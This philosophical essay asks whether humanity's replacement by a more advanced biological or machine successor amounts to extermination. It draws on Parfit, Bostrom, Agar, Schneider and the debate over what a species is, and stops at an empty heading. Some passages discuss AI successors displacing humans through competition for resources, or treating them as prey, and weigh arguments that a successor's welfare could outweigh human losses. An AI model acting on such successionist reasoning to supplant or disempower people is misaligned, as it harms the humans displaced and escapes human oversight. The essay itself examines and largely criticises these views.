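# Is Replacing Humanity with a More Advanced Successor Extermination?

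## The argument and the words it depends on

Since at least the 1980s, some scientists and philosophers have argued that humanity may one day give way to a more advanced successor. The successor might be biological, such as a species created by altering human genes, or artificial, such as a population of intelligent machines. Writers often call such beings posthuman, meaning that their capacities far exceed what any present human can reach. Some who expect a successor also welcome it, and one defence of their view is that humanity would have grown into something new, as a child grows into an adult, rather than been destroyed. Critics reply that a successor may be a separate group with interests of its own, and that calling the change growth hides what happens to the people the successor displaces.

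People who welcome a successor usually describe intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, an image that comes from the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) loosely compared the development of these machines to evolution. He wrote that the best computer-controlled robots of the day resembled the simpler invertebrates, and predicted that robots able to learn as mammals do would follow within half a century. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky (1994) answered yes, "but they will be our children". He expected people to turn themselves into machines by replacing worn-out organs, then parts of the brain, then everything, so he saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them".

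Charles Rubin (2003), in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, rejected replacing humanity with a more advanced successor as a project for human extinction. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, classes it as "pro-extinctionism", the view that the human species should die out. A newer term, "AI successionism", refers to the view that artificial minds should inherit the world even if humans then cease to exist. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to this label because many people who reject successionism still want posthumans to supplant the human species, provided they are transformed human beings.

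The comparison with growing up, or identity analogy, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can change almost entirely over a lifetime without dying.
2. Humanity stands to its successor as the child stands to the adult.
3. So the replacement of humanity by its successor is not extermination.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is harder to defend, and the family image that Moravec and Minsky favour supports it less than it seems to. Minsky's essay conflates two relationships by describing the machines both as our children and as what we turn into, part by part. Only the second description supports the premise, because a child and the later adult are the same person. A parent and a child are two people, and the parent can die while the child flourishes.

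The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Humanity, unlike a person, has more than eight billion members, and a group can outlast its members. A football club outlives the players who founded it, and it would still exist if someone murdered its entire squad. So even if humanity did carry on in its successor, someone might have exterminated the humans alive at the time. A defender of the argument has to add that the change kills nobody, which depends on how the change happens.

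### Extinction, replacement and extermination

Extinction is the dying out of a kind, whatever the cause. A surname goes extinct when its last bearer dies childless at ninety, and nobody has done anyone any harm. Replacement is a change after which the successor exists and *Homo sapiens* does not, however it came about. A bus company that buys an electric bus each time a diesel one wears out will end up with an all-electric fleet. It would have the same fleet if it had sent every diesel to the crusher on a single afternoon. Extermination is the deliberate destruction of a group, either by killing its members or by making their survival impossible, which is what a pest controller does to the rats in a cellar. (International law defines the word more narrowly.)

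"Replacement" describes the world before and after a change, whereas "extermination" describes what somebody did in between. A successor that shot every human being would also have replaced humanity. The conclusion of the identity analogy therefore cannot hold for every replacement, and the useful question is which ones it holds for.

"Human extinction" can mean different things. Torres (2025), in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, counts at least six kinds, two of which matter here. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction happens if it also leaves no successor. Permanently replacing humanity would therefore cause terminal extinction but not final extinction. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmentalist group, wants final extinction because an intelligent successor might keep wrecking the biosphere. People who favour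 replacement dread final extinction but accept, or even hope for, terminal extinction.

Torres accuses many in Silicon Valley of exploiting the ambiguity by warning against "human extinction", which the public hears as a promise to protect the species, when they mean only that someone should be left to carry on. The ambiguity is real. Torres notes that many futurists define humanity to include any successors it may have, and some add that those successors must have a moral status comparable to ours. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the senses of the word, distinguishes the dictionary's meaning, all living human beings taken together, from the scientific use of "human" for any member of the genus *Homo*. In the scientific sense, a new species of the genus could follow *Homo sapiens* and still be human, but a machine could not. Someone who openly states a wide definition is hardly deceiving anyone.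 But no definition can settle whether anyone was wronged, because it changes only what people call the survivors, not what happened to those who died.

Torres also separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows it. Two people may agree that a pandemic that ended the species would be bad, but for quite different reasons. One is thinking of the suffering and of some eight billion lives cut short. The other is thinking mainly of the people who would then never exist, which the astronomer Carl Sagan put at 500 trillion if humanity lasts another ten million years on Earth. The philosopher Derek Parfit took the second view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference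 between the two wars was far bigger, because only the second would end humanity's entire future.

Replacement complicates this division. If the successors live good lives, much of the future that Parfit feared losing still happens, with successors living in it instead of humans. Someone who objects only to Being Extinct may then find little to regret, while someone who objects to Going Extinct still cares how humanity ended.

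### The same thing, or something just like it

The identity analogy concerns numerical identity, which is the relation of being one and the same thing, whatever has changed about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) gives the example of a single pan that is cold at one time and hot at another. Exact likeness is a different relation, since two pans from one production line can be exactly alike and are still two pans. A child and the adult of forty years later are one person, though they are not much alike. A critic therefore cannot refute the analogy merely by listing how different the successor would be, and a supporter cannot establish it by showing how closely a machine resembles somebody.

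Numerical identity is also transitive, so if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. If the child is the adult and the adult is the later posthuman, then the child is the posthuman, however different the two seem. A long series of small changes preserves identity only if each change does.

Philosophers call "child" a phase sortal, a term for a kind that a thing can leave without ceasing to exist. A substance sortal is a term for a kind that a thing belongs to for as long as it exists. The second premise treats "human" as a phase sortal, so that humanity could stop being human as a girl stops being a child. A supporter then needs to name the longer-lived thing that passes through the human phase. It could be a line of descent, a civilisation or intelligence as such, and whether it survives the replacement depends on which one the supporter picks. The philosopher Peter Geach denied that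 there is such a thing as plain sameness, and held that *a* can be the same *F* as *b* without being the same *G*. Many who think he went too far still accept that when someone calls two things "the same", we need to ask "the same what?" Machines that kept up human languages, laws and libraries might have a fair claim to be the same civilisation, but they would not be the same species, and the claim would not show whether any particular person had lived through the change.

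### The separate-group objection

The reply to the identity analogy has two forms, which need different evidence. The conceptual form is that the successor is not us. Rubin asked who "we" are in statements such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "we will be software", which assumes a continuity that Kurzweil had not shown. The machine would think far faster than the person it came from, sense the world through other channels, forget nothing and want different things. Moravec had conceded that in the long run each immortal would become "a completely changed being", with its present memories in a dusty archive at best.

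It is a good question, though much of Rubin's evidence concerns likeness rather than identity. He allows that the closest parallel to the machine and its human precursor is an adult and the baby that adult once was. He adds that even this link feels tenuous to adults, who rely on other people's word that the baby in the photograph is them. That is true, but the adult and the baby are still the same person. Rubin's point has more force when applied to what anyone has reason to want. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* presents it as a dilemma. If identity is only a matter of mental or physical patterns, becoming posthuman looks possible, but then, on Parfit's reasoning, personal survival loses the importance that made the change attractive. If the ordinary, intuitive view of identity is right, survival keeps its importance, but the enthusiast has yet to explain how anyone could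 survive the change.

The predictive form of the argument does not depend on metaphysics. It holds that, whatever the successor is, it will treat humans as outsiders or humans will treat it as one. Moravec expected the mind children to treat people as parents. Rubin thought they would more likely treat a beaten competitor as prey, because human moral restraints suit human biology, and beings who redesign themselves need not keep them. But Rubin also insisted that nobody today can understand what such beings would want, and if so, Rubin's prediction is as much a guess as Moravec's. Torres offers a firmer mechanism, which is competition for resources. Successors with better uses for the land and energy that humans consume could get rid of them without hating them. Torres concludes that people who are merely indifferent to the species' fate once posthumans arrive are, in practice, helping to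 end it.

That forecast applies only if some humans are left over because they refuse the change, cannot afford it, or don't hear of it until it is done. If everybody took Minsky's gradual route, there would be no separate group to mistreat.

Humans could also be the first to turn hostile. In Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century novel *Erewhon*, the inhabitants destroy most of their machines to preserve their own humanity. Rubin took from Butler the idea that the time to act may come before the machines show what they can do.

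### Four questions

Since replacements can differ so much in how they happen and in what they leave behind, it helps to ask the same things of each:

1. Does anyone die who would otherwise have lived?
2. Did those replaced agree?
3. By what relation, if any, does the successor continue them?
4. Whose interests decide the matter?

Whether a death counts as caused by the change depends on what would have happened without it. A woman who dies of old age while posthumans multiply elsewhere would have died anyway, so her death doesn't count, but the death of a farmer who starves because machines have taken the fields does. People who are never born do not count as deaths. Parfit would count their absence as a loss, but it should be counted separately.

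It is unclear who could agree to such a change on everyone's behalf. Rubin wondered whether writers who announce what "we" will become have a Chinese peasant in mind. A vote in California would not bind the peasant, and even a global majority probably could not consent for people who wish to stay as they are. Accepting a change is also not agreement if refusing it means ruin. Moravec wrote that survival in the long run would require changes "not of our choosing", so a person might choose the first change freely and be forced into the later ones.

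Candidates for the relation between the successor and those it replaces include numerical identity, biological descent and psychological continuity, which is a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits. The philosopher Adam Morton (2018), in *Species Identity*, prefers continuity of values. He extends to species Parfit's idea that what should matter to people is whether someone later carries on their point of view and concerns, not whether that someone is literally the same person. If our descendants had plenty of human DNA but were selfish, aggressive and careless of the planet, and tortured children as an art form, Morton thinks we should hesitate to leave them a habitable world, and should even help a rival species that shares our values. He says we should make sacrifices for beings who would look after the Earth and one another much better than humans do.

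Morton acknowledges that beings so much wiser than us would not share all our values, because they would have thought them through further than we can. The test therefore becomes whether their values are *developments* of ours. He offers no way to tell a development from a departure, and the successors would be best placed to judge.

The last question is whose interests count: those of the humans alive at the time, those of the successors, or a total that includes both. Torres reports the view that *Homo sapiens* should not linger, since it would use up resources that posthumans could turn into value more efficiently. That follows readily if one adds up welfare regardless of whose it is, but not if the people facing replacement may give special weight to their own lives and projects. Rubin found nothing in evolutionary theory that obliges a species to commit suicide. Someone can accept that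 the successors would live better than humans do and still deny that this gives them any claim to the humans' place.

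## A child who becomes an adult, and an adult who becomes posthuman

A five-year-old who grows up to be thirty-five has lost their small body, their opinions, their friendships and most of their memories, but they haven't died, and nobody mourns them. The identity analogy relies on this case, so its strength depends on what lets the child survive the change and whether the same thing would let an adult survive a larger one.

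### Connections and chains

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, built his answer out of direct psychological connections, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. A lasting belief, desire or character trait is also a direct connection. *Connectedness* consists of these connections and comes in degrees, since someone may have thousands of connections to themselves yesterday and only a handful to themselves thirty years ago. It is strong when the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

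Personal identity cannot consist in strong connectedness, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. Susan Schneider's *Future Minds* (2008) retells an example that Thomas Reid published in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag, and still remembers the flogging. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If identity consisted in direct memory, the boy would be the officer and the officer would be the general, but the boy would not be the general. Parfit avoids this contradiction by relying on a chain of strong connections from each day to the next, so the general does not have to remember being the boy.

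Suppose that 95 per cent of a person's connections to any given time survive each further year, while new ones keep forming. After *n* years the share left is 0.95ⁿ, which is 49 per cent at 14 years and about 13 per cent at 40. If a strong connection requires at least half, a woman of fifty is not strongly connected to herself at ten. But she is strongly connected to herself a year earlier, and the same holds for every year back to age ten, so this unbroken chain makes her the same person as the girl. Real lives are less regular, and Parfit (1973) remarks in *Later selves and moral principles* that old men can be closer to themselves in childhood than to themselves in youth.

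Slow change preserves continuity however far it goes. Someone who lost half of their existing connections every year would still keep 99.8 per cent of them from one day to the next, and so would count as continuous, even though less than a thousandth of the original connections would remain after ten years. This helps anyone who hopes to become posthuman gradually, but only if continuity is what they care about, and Parfit thought connectedness was more important.

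Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, had already described identity as all-or-nothing in its logic but a matter of degree in its nature. He later compared this to kinship. A third cousin is as truly a relative as a sister, but a less close one. In the same way, a man's youth is entirely part of his life even if little now links him to it. Parfit thought weak links could matter morally, so that a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confessed to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty might no longer deserve punishment.

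These claims rest on a view that Parfit called Reductionism, which holds that a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of linked physical and mental events, with no soul or other extra ingredient. He compared people with nations and clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If the rules don't settle whether it is the same club, there may be no answer, even though we know all the facts about who met, when, and under what rules. Parfit called such a question empty, and he held that the question of whether a person has survived could be empty too.

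### Dividing in two

Parfit's best-known case is one of fission, in which one person continues equally well as two. He builds it from medical facts in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract reprinted from his 1984 book. People have survived with one hemisphere of the brain after a stroke or injury disabled the other. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have cut the fibres that join the hemispheres, and each half then seemed to have its own stream of consciousness. One patient complained that when he embraced his wife, his left hand sometimes pushed her away. Parfit then imagines identical triplets in an accident that ruins the body of one and the brains of the other two. Surgeons divide the healthy brain and put one half into the body of each of his brothers. Two people wake up with the original man's character, and each seems to remember his life.

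The man cannot be both of the resulting people, because they are separate and might meet years later and play tennis without recognising each other. Nothing makes him one rather than the other, so perhaps he has not survived. But he would have survived if the surgeons had transplanted one half of his brain and thrown the other away, and Parfit asks how the outcome could be a failure when both transplants succeed.

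Parfit concludes that neither of the two resulting people is the original man, and that this hardly matters, because each has everything the man could have wanted from ordinary survival. Parfit calls what matters Relation R, which is connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and he counts any cause as right. Personal identity is R plus uniqueness, since it requires R to hold between one person now and only one person later. The existence of a second patient makes little difference to how the first is related to the original man. Dreading division as much as death would be like refusing a drug that doubles one's years of life on the grounds that taking it is fatal.

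One objection to these cases is that surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower brain. Another comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who doubted that our words have a settled meaning in such unprecedented circumstances. Parfit replied that the cases show what people believe about themselves, not what their words mean. He granted that having a double would be unpleasant in some ways, since both men would want to write the same book and live with the same woman.

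If Parfit is right, the identity analogy becomes easier to defend for a single person. The enthusiast no longer has to prove that the posthuman will be numerically the same as the human, only that Relation R will hold between them. But a machine that engineers build from scratch inherits no one's memories or plans, so however admirable it is, it does not stand in Relation R to anyone.

### Growing up a second time

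In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the child's case to adults. He counts someone as posthuman if at least one of three capacities (healthspan, cognition or emotion) is far beyond the human range. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He sets aside whether it can be done, what it would cost and how it would affect society, so his conclusions apply only to the person who becomes posthuman, not to those who remain human.

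Bostrom asks the reader to imagine gradually becoming posthuman. At first a bad knee heals and hard books start to make sense. The reader trades four hours of television a day for the saxophone and a first novel, and weekends talking about football in the pub for new friends and a campaign for political prisoners. These changes are all within the human range. By the reader's 170th birthday, there is a language, grown out of English, for thoughts that no unenhanced human could have, and there are art forms that need new sensibilities. No single step looks like a death, though a reader may feel sorry for the old friends left behind.

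Being posthuman could be good even if becoming posthuman would not be good for a particular person. Bostrom imagines Joe Bloggs gradually turning into a copy of the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have had the better life, but Bloggs would lose his memories, goals and personality in the process, and so might not survive to enjoy it. A person could instead become posthuman by keeping those things and adding to them. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest if the change is gradual, adds capacities without removing old ones, and leaves the old ones some use. The person should also choose each step freely and competently, keep old memories, many basic desires and many friendships, and be able to fit the change into their life story.

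The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued that nobody should want to live for 200 years or more, because psychological connections could not last that long. (In the toy calculation above, about one connection in 28,500 would be left.) Bostrom answers that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries, and that technology could improve memory. He adds that if Glannon were right, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults do not remember what being a small child was like.

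Bostrom's main argument applies this comparison to every standard of identity. Any standard that counts the infant and the adult as one person must also count someone as the same person after an enhancement no more profound than growing up. A standard strict enough to rule out such an enhancement would also imply that children do not survive growing up, and nobody thinks growing up is a disaster. The argument is hard to fault as far as it goes. Growing up is an enormous change, since an infant cannot talk, plan or count, but an infant also has very little to lose. Adults have marriages, vocations and convictions that took them decades to acquire, and they might lose far more in a change of the same size, even if they survived it.

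Bostrom addresses some of that downside when he discusses commitments. If Mr Bloggs is devoted to a wife who wants, more than almost anything, for him not to become posthuman, Bostrom concedes that the change might be bad for him all things considered. He treats this as a special case because people could still honour most of their commitments afterwards, and would complete many of their projects better. That is probably true of a half-written history book, but less obviously true of a marriage in which the gap between the partners has become like that between an adult and a toddler.

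Parfit described a harder case that involves no technology. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel bound to the young man she married, and may see her husband now as only that man's later self. The husband is psychologically continuous with the young man but no longer shares his ideals, the connection the young man cared about most.

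Another worry is that what is good for a being depends on its way of life. Turning into a rhododendron does a clover no good, so perhaps turning into a posthuman does a human no good. Bostrom replies that a person's interests, unlike a plant's, depend partly on what they want, or would want under certain conditions. He adds that a farmer's reasons to tend her crops give her no reason to remain a farmer. This rebuts the idea that nature has assigned humans a fixed role, but it is no argument against someone who has considered becoming posthuman and wants to go on living as a human being. Bostrom accepts that there may be such people.

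### Agar against a second childhood

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have also used childhood to expose status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. John Danaher sets out the comparison in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014). Children want to climb trees, play hide-and-seek and read comic books. They lose much of that desire as they grow up, which is slightly sad, but most adults are still glad they grew up. If maturing once was worth the loss, maturing again by becoming posthuman may be too, and anyone who welcomes the first change but rejects the second has to point to a difference between them.

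The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks the two transitions differ. In Danaher's reconstruction of the argument from *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar holds that autobiographical memory, which people use to place and organise their experiences, is crucial to identity. On his account, people reconstruct the past each time they remember it, using whatever mental abilities they have at the time. Radical enhancement might alter those abilities so much that the enhanced person could no longer remember the earlier life as their own, because nothing in it would seem significant.

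Better memory, Bostrom's answer to Glannon, would not help here, because a posthuman could remember a first date perfectly and still feel about it roughly as most adults feel about learning to use a potty. Parfit quotes a passage in which Marcel Proust's narrator dreads losing the people he loves, and dreads even more that one day he will not mind having lost them.

Agar also answers the comparison with childhood. Children acquire their skills slowly and by practice, whereas an implant that took over the brain's mathematical work would provide an ability almost at once. More important, he thinks of adulthood as the stage at which a being can make final and decisive plans for its life, and of childhood as preparation for it. Adults who expect radical enhancement would become children again in this sense, because all their plans would depend on the approval of a later self whose values they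 cannot predict. They would also have no posthuman parents to guide them. If each enhanced self wanted a further enhancement, this childhood would never end.

Danaher argues that defining adulthood as the stage that settles life plans comes close to assuming the conclusion, and he doubts that any one period of a life should have authority over the others. He sees no reason why the change could not be gradual, and the first people to undergo it could guide the rest. He also objects that Agar compares enhancement with a rather ideal human adulthood, when the real alternative might be death.

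Agar (2014) replies in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that adults' authority comes from their rational capacities. Parents rightly stop eight-year-olds from marrying or joining the army, however good the children's reasons, because the adults they become will be better informed. But most children want to grow up, whereas an adult who does not expect to be enhanced can reject an imaginary superior judge's verdict on their love for a spouse or lifelong passion for Jane Austen. Agar adds that harmful changes, such as dementia, can also be gradual.

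Dementia is a fair counterexample to the view that a person survives any change that is gradual enough, since many small changes can add up to a change of any size. But it is a poor model of enhancement, because it destroys abilities and adds none. Agar also concedes that being posthuman is not objectively inferior, that he would accept a risk of death to escape a greater one, as when someone jumps from a car heading for a cliff, and that his argument gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. His remaining claim is about prudence. It gives people with particular attachments a good reason to decline enhancement, but it does not show that those who accept it have died.

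### Whether the enhanced person is you

Schneider thinks an adult who becomes posthuman might not survive the change. In her example, you add an internet connection to your retina and extra circuits to your working memory in 2025, count as posthuman by 2060, and are superintelligent by 2600. These enhancements benefit you only if you still exist at the end. Some properties are essential to a thing. An espresso machine is still the same machine after it is switched off, but not after it melts. If an enhancement removed one of your essential properties, the person with the sharper mind would be someone else. Schneider writes that knowingly choosing such an enhancement would be "tantamount to suicide".

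Which properties are essential depends on what a person is. If you are a soul, your survival depends on whether the soul stays with the altered body. If you are the particular matter of your brain and body, any implant that replaces some of that matter threatens your survival. Schneider finds that transhumanists, who want to use technology to surpass human limits, mostly hold what Kurzweil calls patternism. On this view, which is related to Parfit's, a person is a pattern of memories and mental organisation. Patternists have clear answers in extreme cases. Tiny robots that repair ageing cells leave the pattern intact, but a procedure that erased a whole childhood would not. Patternists have little basis for judging the cases in between. Deleting a few bad chess habits may be harmless, but it is less clear whether you would survive deleting your memories of a love affair or adding a sense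 such as echolocation.

Schneider also imagines a course of treatment in which a doctor replaces one per cent of your neurons at each visit with artificial ones that do the same job. You are clearly still there after the first visit, but she argues that after a hundred the patient is like a replica that a machine has assembled on another planet from a scan of your brain, and she is sure that the replica would not be you. Yet no particular percentage could mark the point where you stopped existing, so she concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

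That conclusion is too hasty. A scanner makes its copy all at once and could leave the original alive, which is a problem for copying minds into machines. But the patient has a single unbroken history, as ordinary people do while their bodies replace the molecules in their cells. Parfit would also deny that there has to be a sharp line between surviving and not surviving. Midway through the treatment, whether the patient has survived may be an empty question, like the one about the club. Schneider's stronger objection is that transhumanists have not said which changes a person can survive.

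In the worst case, each enhanced person is somebody new, and every human who took the treatment has died from a procedure they asked for. If they understood the risk and were free to refuse, their deaths were suicides or terrible mistakes, but not an extermination, because nobody set out to destroy anybody else. That would change if someone had deliberately lied to them about the risk or left them no way to survive as they were.

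### Who pays and who gains

Parents impose vaccinations, early bedtimes and long division even when children object. This is excusable because the child who bears the hardship is the same person as the adult who benefits. Parfit tests this idea with a case he calls the Child's Burden. We must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child that would bring a greater benefit either to the same child in adult life or to someone else, such as a younger brother. Most people would say that imposing it for the child's own later good at least cannot be unfair, but that imposing it for the brother's good may well be.

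Philosophers call the fact behind this judgement the separateness of persons. Each person has their own life, and a gain in one life does not make up for a loss in another. John Rawls appealed to it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) against utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total of benefits minus burdens, whoever receives them. He objected that they apply to a whole society a principle of choice that suits one person. Someone may sensibly accept one bad year for the sake of ten good ones, but the same reasoning does not justify giving the bad year to a neighbour. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People suffer at the dentist now to suffer less later, but a society cannot do the same, because no social entity makes the sacrifice and then enjoys the reward. There are only different individuals, and a person sacrificed for the others has only one life.

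The identity analogy depends on humanity being one long-lived individual. The losses of this century and the achievements of a later one would then fall within a single life, and the good years would compensate for the bad. In fact, a nurse who dies because successors have taken her town's electricity gains nothing when one of them composes better music than Mozart's three centuries later, even if the composer is grateful to her. Parfit allows that benefits to those we love can compensate us for a burden, but not benefits to total strangers.

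Even so, he thought the boundary between persons matters less than Rawls supposed. If a person's identity over time consists only of connections and continuity, both the unity of each life and the division between lives are less deep than most people believe. The boundaries between lives are then more like the borders between countries than the lines between squares on a chessboard. Suppose we can help only one of two nations, and can do less good for the one whose people suffered more in earlier centuries. Few would choose that nation in order to even out the suffering in the two histories. Parfit suggests that if people are like nations, we may decide to relieve as much suffering as we can, regardless of whose it is.

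This reply relies on a distinction between compensating for a burden and outweighing it. Parfit agrees that a benefit to a stranger cannot compensate the person who bears the burden, but he holds that a large enough benefit may still morally outweigh it. The philosopher David Gauthier had objected that anyone who maximises benefits for mankind must suppose that mankind is a "super-person". Parfit answered that someone could reach the same policy by believing that individual people are less unified, without believing that mankind is more unified. He also denied that mankind is a super-organism. So although Parfit did more than any other philosopher to weaken the separateness of persons, he does not support picturing humanity as one individual growing up.

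Parfit's view is awkward for the analogy in another way. If the adult is only weakly connected to the child, hardship imposed for the adult's sake begins to look unfair to the child, a little like hardship imposed for the brother's sake. Parfit accepts that principles of fairness might then apply even within a single life. But he thinks they would also carry less weight, and he claims only that this gives utilitarians some support. A reader who applies these principles within a life and still gives them full weight will end up thinking that growing up is slightly like being replaced, which is the reverse of what the analogy was meant to show.

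If Parfit is right about the weight, a supporter of the successor can argue that its happiness outweighs what humans lose. But this is an argument that the loss was worth it, and someone could make it for a successor that had killed everybody. The comparison with growing up implies that nobody would be lost, which is credible only if each human being becomes posthuman personally and by choice. Species usually change as parents die and slightly different children take their place, so no individual lives through the change.

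## A species that changes gradually into another

Suppose a woman alive today stood in line with her mother, her grandmother and so on, going back two million years. At 25 years to a generation, the line would hold 80,000 women. Those at the far end would have much smaller brains than ours, and no biologist would place them in *Homo sapiens*. Yet every woman in the line belongs to the same species as her mother. If the line continues in the same way, it may one day reach beings who are not *Homo sapiens* either. This kind of gradual change looks more like growing up than any other way a successor could arise.

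Biologists call change within a single line of descent anagenesis, and the splitting of one line into separate branches cladogenesis. A species undergoes pseudoextinction when it disappears only because its descendants have changed enough to get a new name. Dinosaurs are the usual example, because birds descend from them, but the term fits only the few dinosaurs that were ancestors of birds. *Triceratops* left no descendants, so it is truly extinct even though birds survive.

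The line of women can pass from one species to another without a break because "can interbreed with" is not transitive. Suppose, for simplicity, that two people can have fertile children if fewer than 50,000 generations separate them. Every woman in the line could have had children with a man of her mother's generation, but a woman from one end could not have had children with a man from the other. Similarly, a chain of memories links Reid's old general to a boy he no longer remembers being. Nothing in the line marks where one species ends. The people who name fossils have to choose a place, and they often choose a gap in the fossil record rather than a point where anything special happened.

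The change kills nobody, although natural selection depends on some individuals dying young or having fewer children than others. A gene that protects against malaria spreads because malaria kills more of the people who lack it, but those people would have died of malaria even if their species had never become another. The change happens without anyone's agreement, but no one loses anything by it. Each generation lives among its own kind and raises children who resemble their parents about as much as children usually do. Because no one directs the change, it isn't decided by anyone's interests. If *Homo sapiens* ended this way, it would be a terminal extinction by Torres's definition, but it would have no victims.

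### Species as individuals

Whether the lineage is also a single thing from beginning to end depends on what a species is. On the traditional view, a species is a class, like gold, and anything with the defining properties belongs to it. The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in 1974 that a species is instead an individual, with a beginning and an end. The philosopher David Hull, in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), argued that species must be historical entities of this kind to play their part in evolution.

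The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* describes Hull's argument that a species must be continuous in space and time. Samples of copper can come from any planet or century, because they don't need to be connected to one another to count as copper. Species, however, evolve. Natural selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on to their offspring, which requires a causal link between each generation and the next. On Hull's view, an organism is therefore part of its species, as a hand is part of a body, rather than an example of it, and resembling the members of a species is not enough to belong to it.

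If Hull is right, a species can change a great deal and still be the same species. According to *A (Not-so-radical) Solution to the Species Problem*, this is no more of a problem than how an organism can change and remain the same organism. Being human would mean belonging to the human lineage, not being rational or sociable, since a human baby may lack either capacity. Very strange descendants could therefore still be human, but a machine that behaved exactly like us could not, because it would have no human parents.

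This gives the identity analogy the longer-lived thing it needs, which is the lineage. But if the lineage is a single species throughout, humanity has not been replaced, and the analogy has no replacement to excuse. If the later stages count as a new species, humanity has been replaced, and the line of descent survives but *Homo sapiens* does not.

Ingo Brigandt writes in *Biological Species* that the view that species are individuals remains dominant, at least among biologists. Philosophers have raised several objections. Philip Kitcher thinks species are sets of organisms, and only some of these sets have to be continuous. He cites the lizard *Cnemidophorus tesselatus*, which arose when two other species hybridised. If the first hybrids had all died and the same two species had later produced others just like them, Kitcher would count both populations as one species, though no line of descent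 joins them. Marc Ereshefsky (2014) replies in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency* that two separate populations are unlikely to evolve in the same way even from the same start. He cites an experiment in which biologists founded twelve populations from a single bacterium and kept them in identical conditions. After thousands of generations, only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, because the necessary mutations had occurred in the right order.

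Richard Boyd offers a rival account, in which a species is a cluster of traits that tend to occur together, along with the mechanisms that keep them together, such as interbreeding. Dogs usually have four legs, but a three-legged dog is still a dog. This is less rigid than the traditional view, but membership in a species still ultimately depends on similarity. A lineage that changed enough would therefore stop being the same species even if its line of descent were unbroken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that species also contain lasting differences, such as those between males and females or between caterpillars and butterflies, and that common descent is what unites such different creatures. Michael Devitt goes further than Boyd and argues that each species has an inner nature that explains its members' typical traits, such as the zebra's stripes. On his view too, enough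 change would end humanity.

*The individuality of species* (Quarfood 1999) concludes that we can think of species as individuals but don't have to, and that philosophers have somewhat exaggerated the importance of the question. That seems right for the ethics of replacement. Kitcher, Boyd, Devitt and Hull would disagree about whether the women at the two ends of the line belong to one species, but none of their theories implies that anyone died to bring about a change of species.

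Hull's thesis would not excuse a violent replacement either. If people are parts of humanity as cells are parts of a body, humanity could survive the murder of most of them, just as a football club could survive the murder of its squad. An individual in Hull's sense also need not have interests, since Mount Etna is an individual with a long history and nothing is good or bad for it.

### When the line branches

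In cladogenesis, one species splits into two. This resembles fission, the case of the man whose brain surgeons divide between two bodies, because the original cannot be identical with both of its descendants. The entomologist Willi Hennig treated species much as Parfit later treated persons, holding that a parent species ends when it splits and that both branches are new. An amoeba that divides likewise leaves two amoebas and no parent. Other biologists hold that the parent species survives if a small population leaves and the main one carries on as before, as a hydra survives when it grows a bud that drops off.

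If everybody's descendants change together, nothing else has a better claim to be the continuation of humanity. But if half of them change and half do not, the unchanged half has the better claim to be *Homo sapiens*, and the successor is a new species that branched off from it. If the unchanged half later died out, it would have gone extinct without descendants, as *Triceratops* did, even if the other half flourished. Parfit's view that identity is not what matters would not change this. He thought that a man who divides has lost little, because two people carry on his life. But if somebody then shot one of those two, the other's survival would not excuse the killing.

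It can take a long time to find out whether a branch is a new species. Ereshefsky argues that a population that splits off is the start of a new species only if its descendants later become independent of the parent species. He compares this to a newspaper announcing the outbreak of "World War I", a name nobody could have used until there was a second. Even organisms with extra sets of chromosomes, which some philosophers treat as instant new species, usually die out because they keep mating with the parent stock and the offspring are not viable. Branches can also keep interbreeding after they split. The ancestors of humans seem to have interbred occasionally with those of chimpanzees and bonobos for up to a million years after the two lines separated, according to Evolving Thoughts' *When do species begin*.

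The first members of a successor population might differ very little from everyone else, and neither they nor their neighbours could know whether they had founded a species. This makes the conceptual form of the separate-group objection hard to apply early on. The predictive form is easier to apply, because people can treat one another as outsiders long before a biologist would classify them as different species.

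### The Neanderthals

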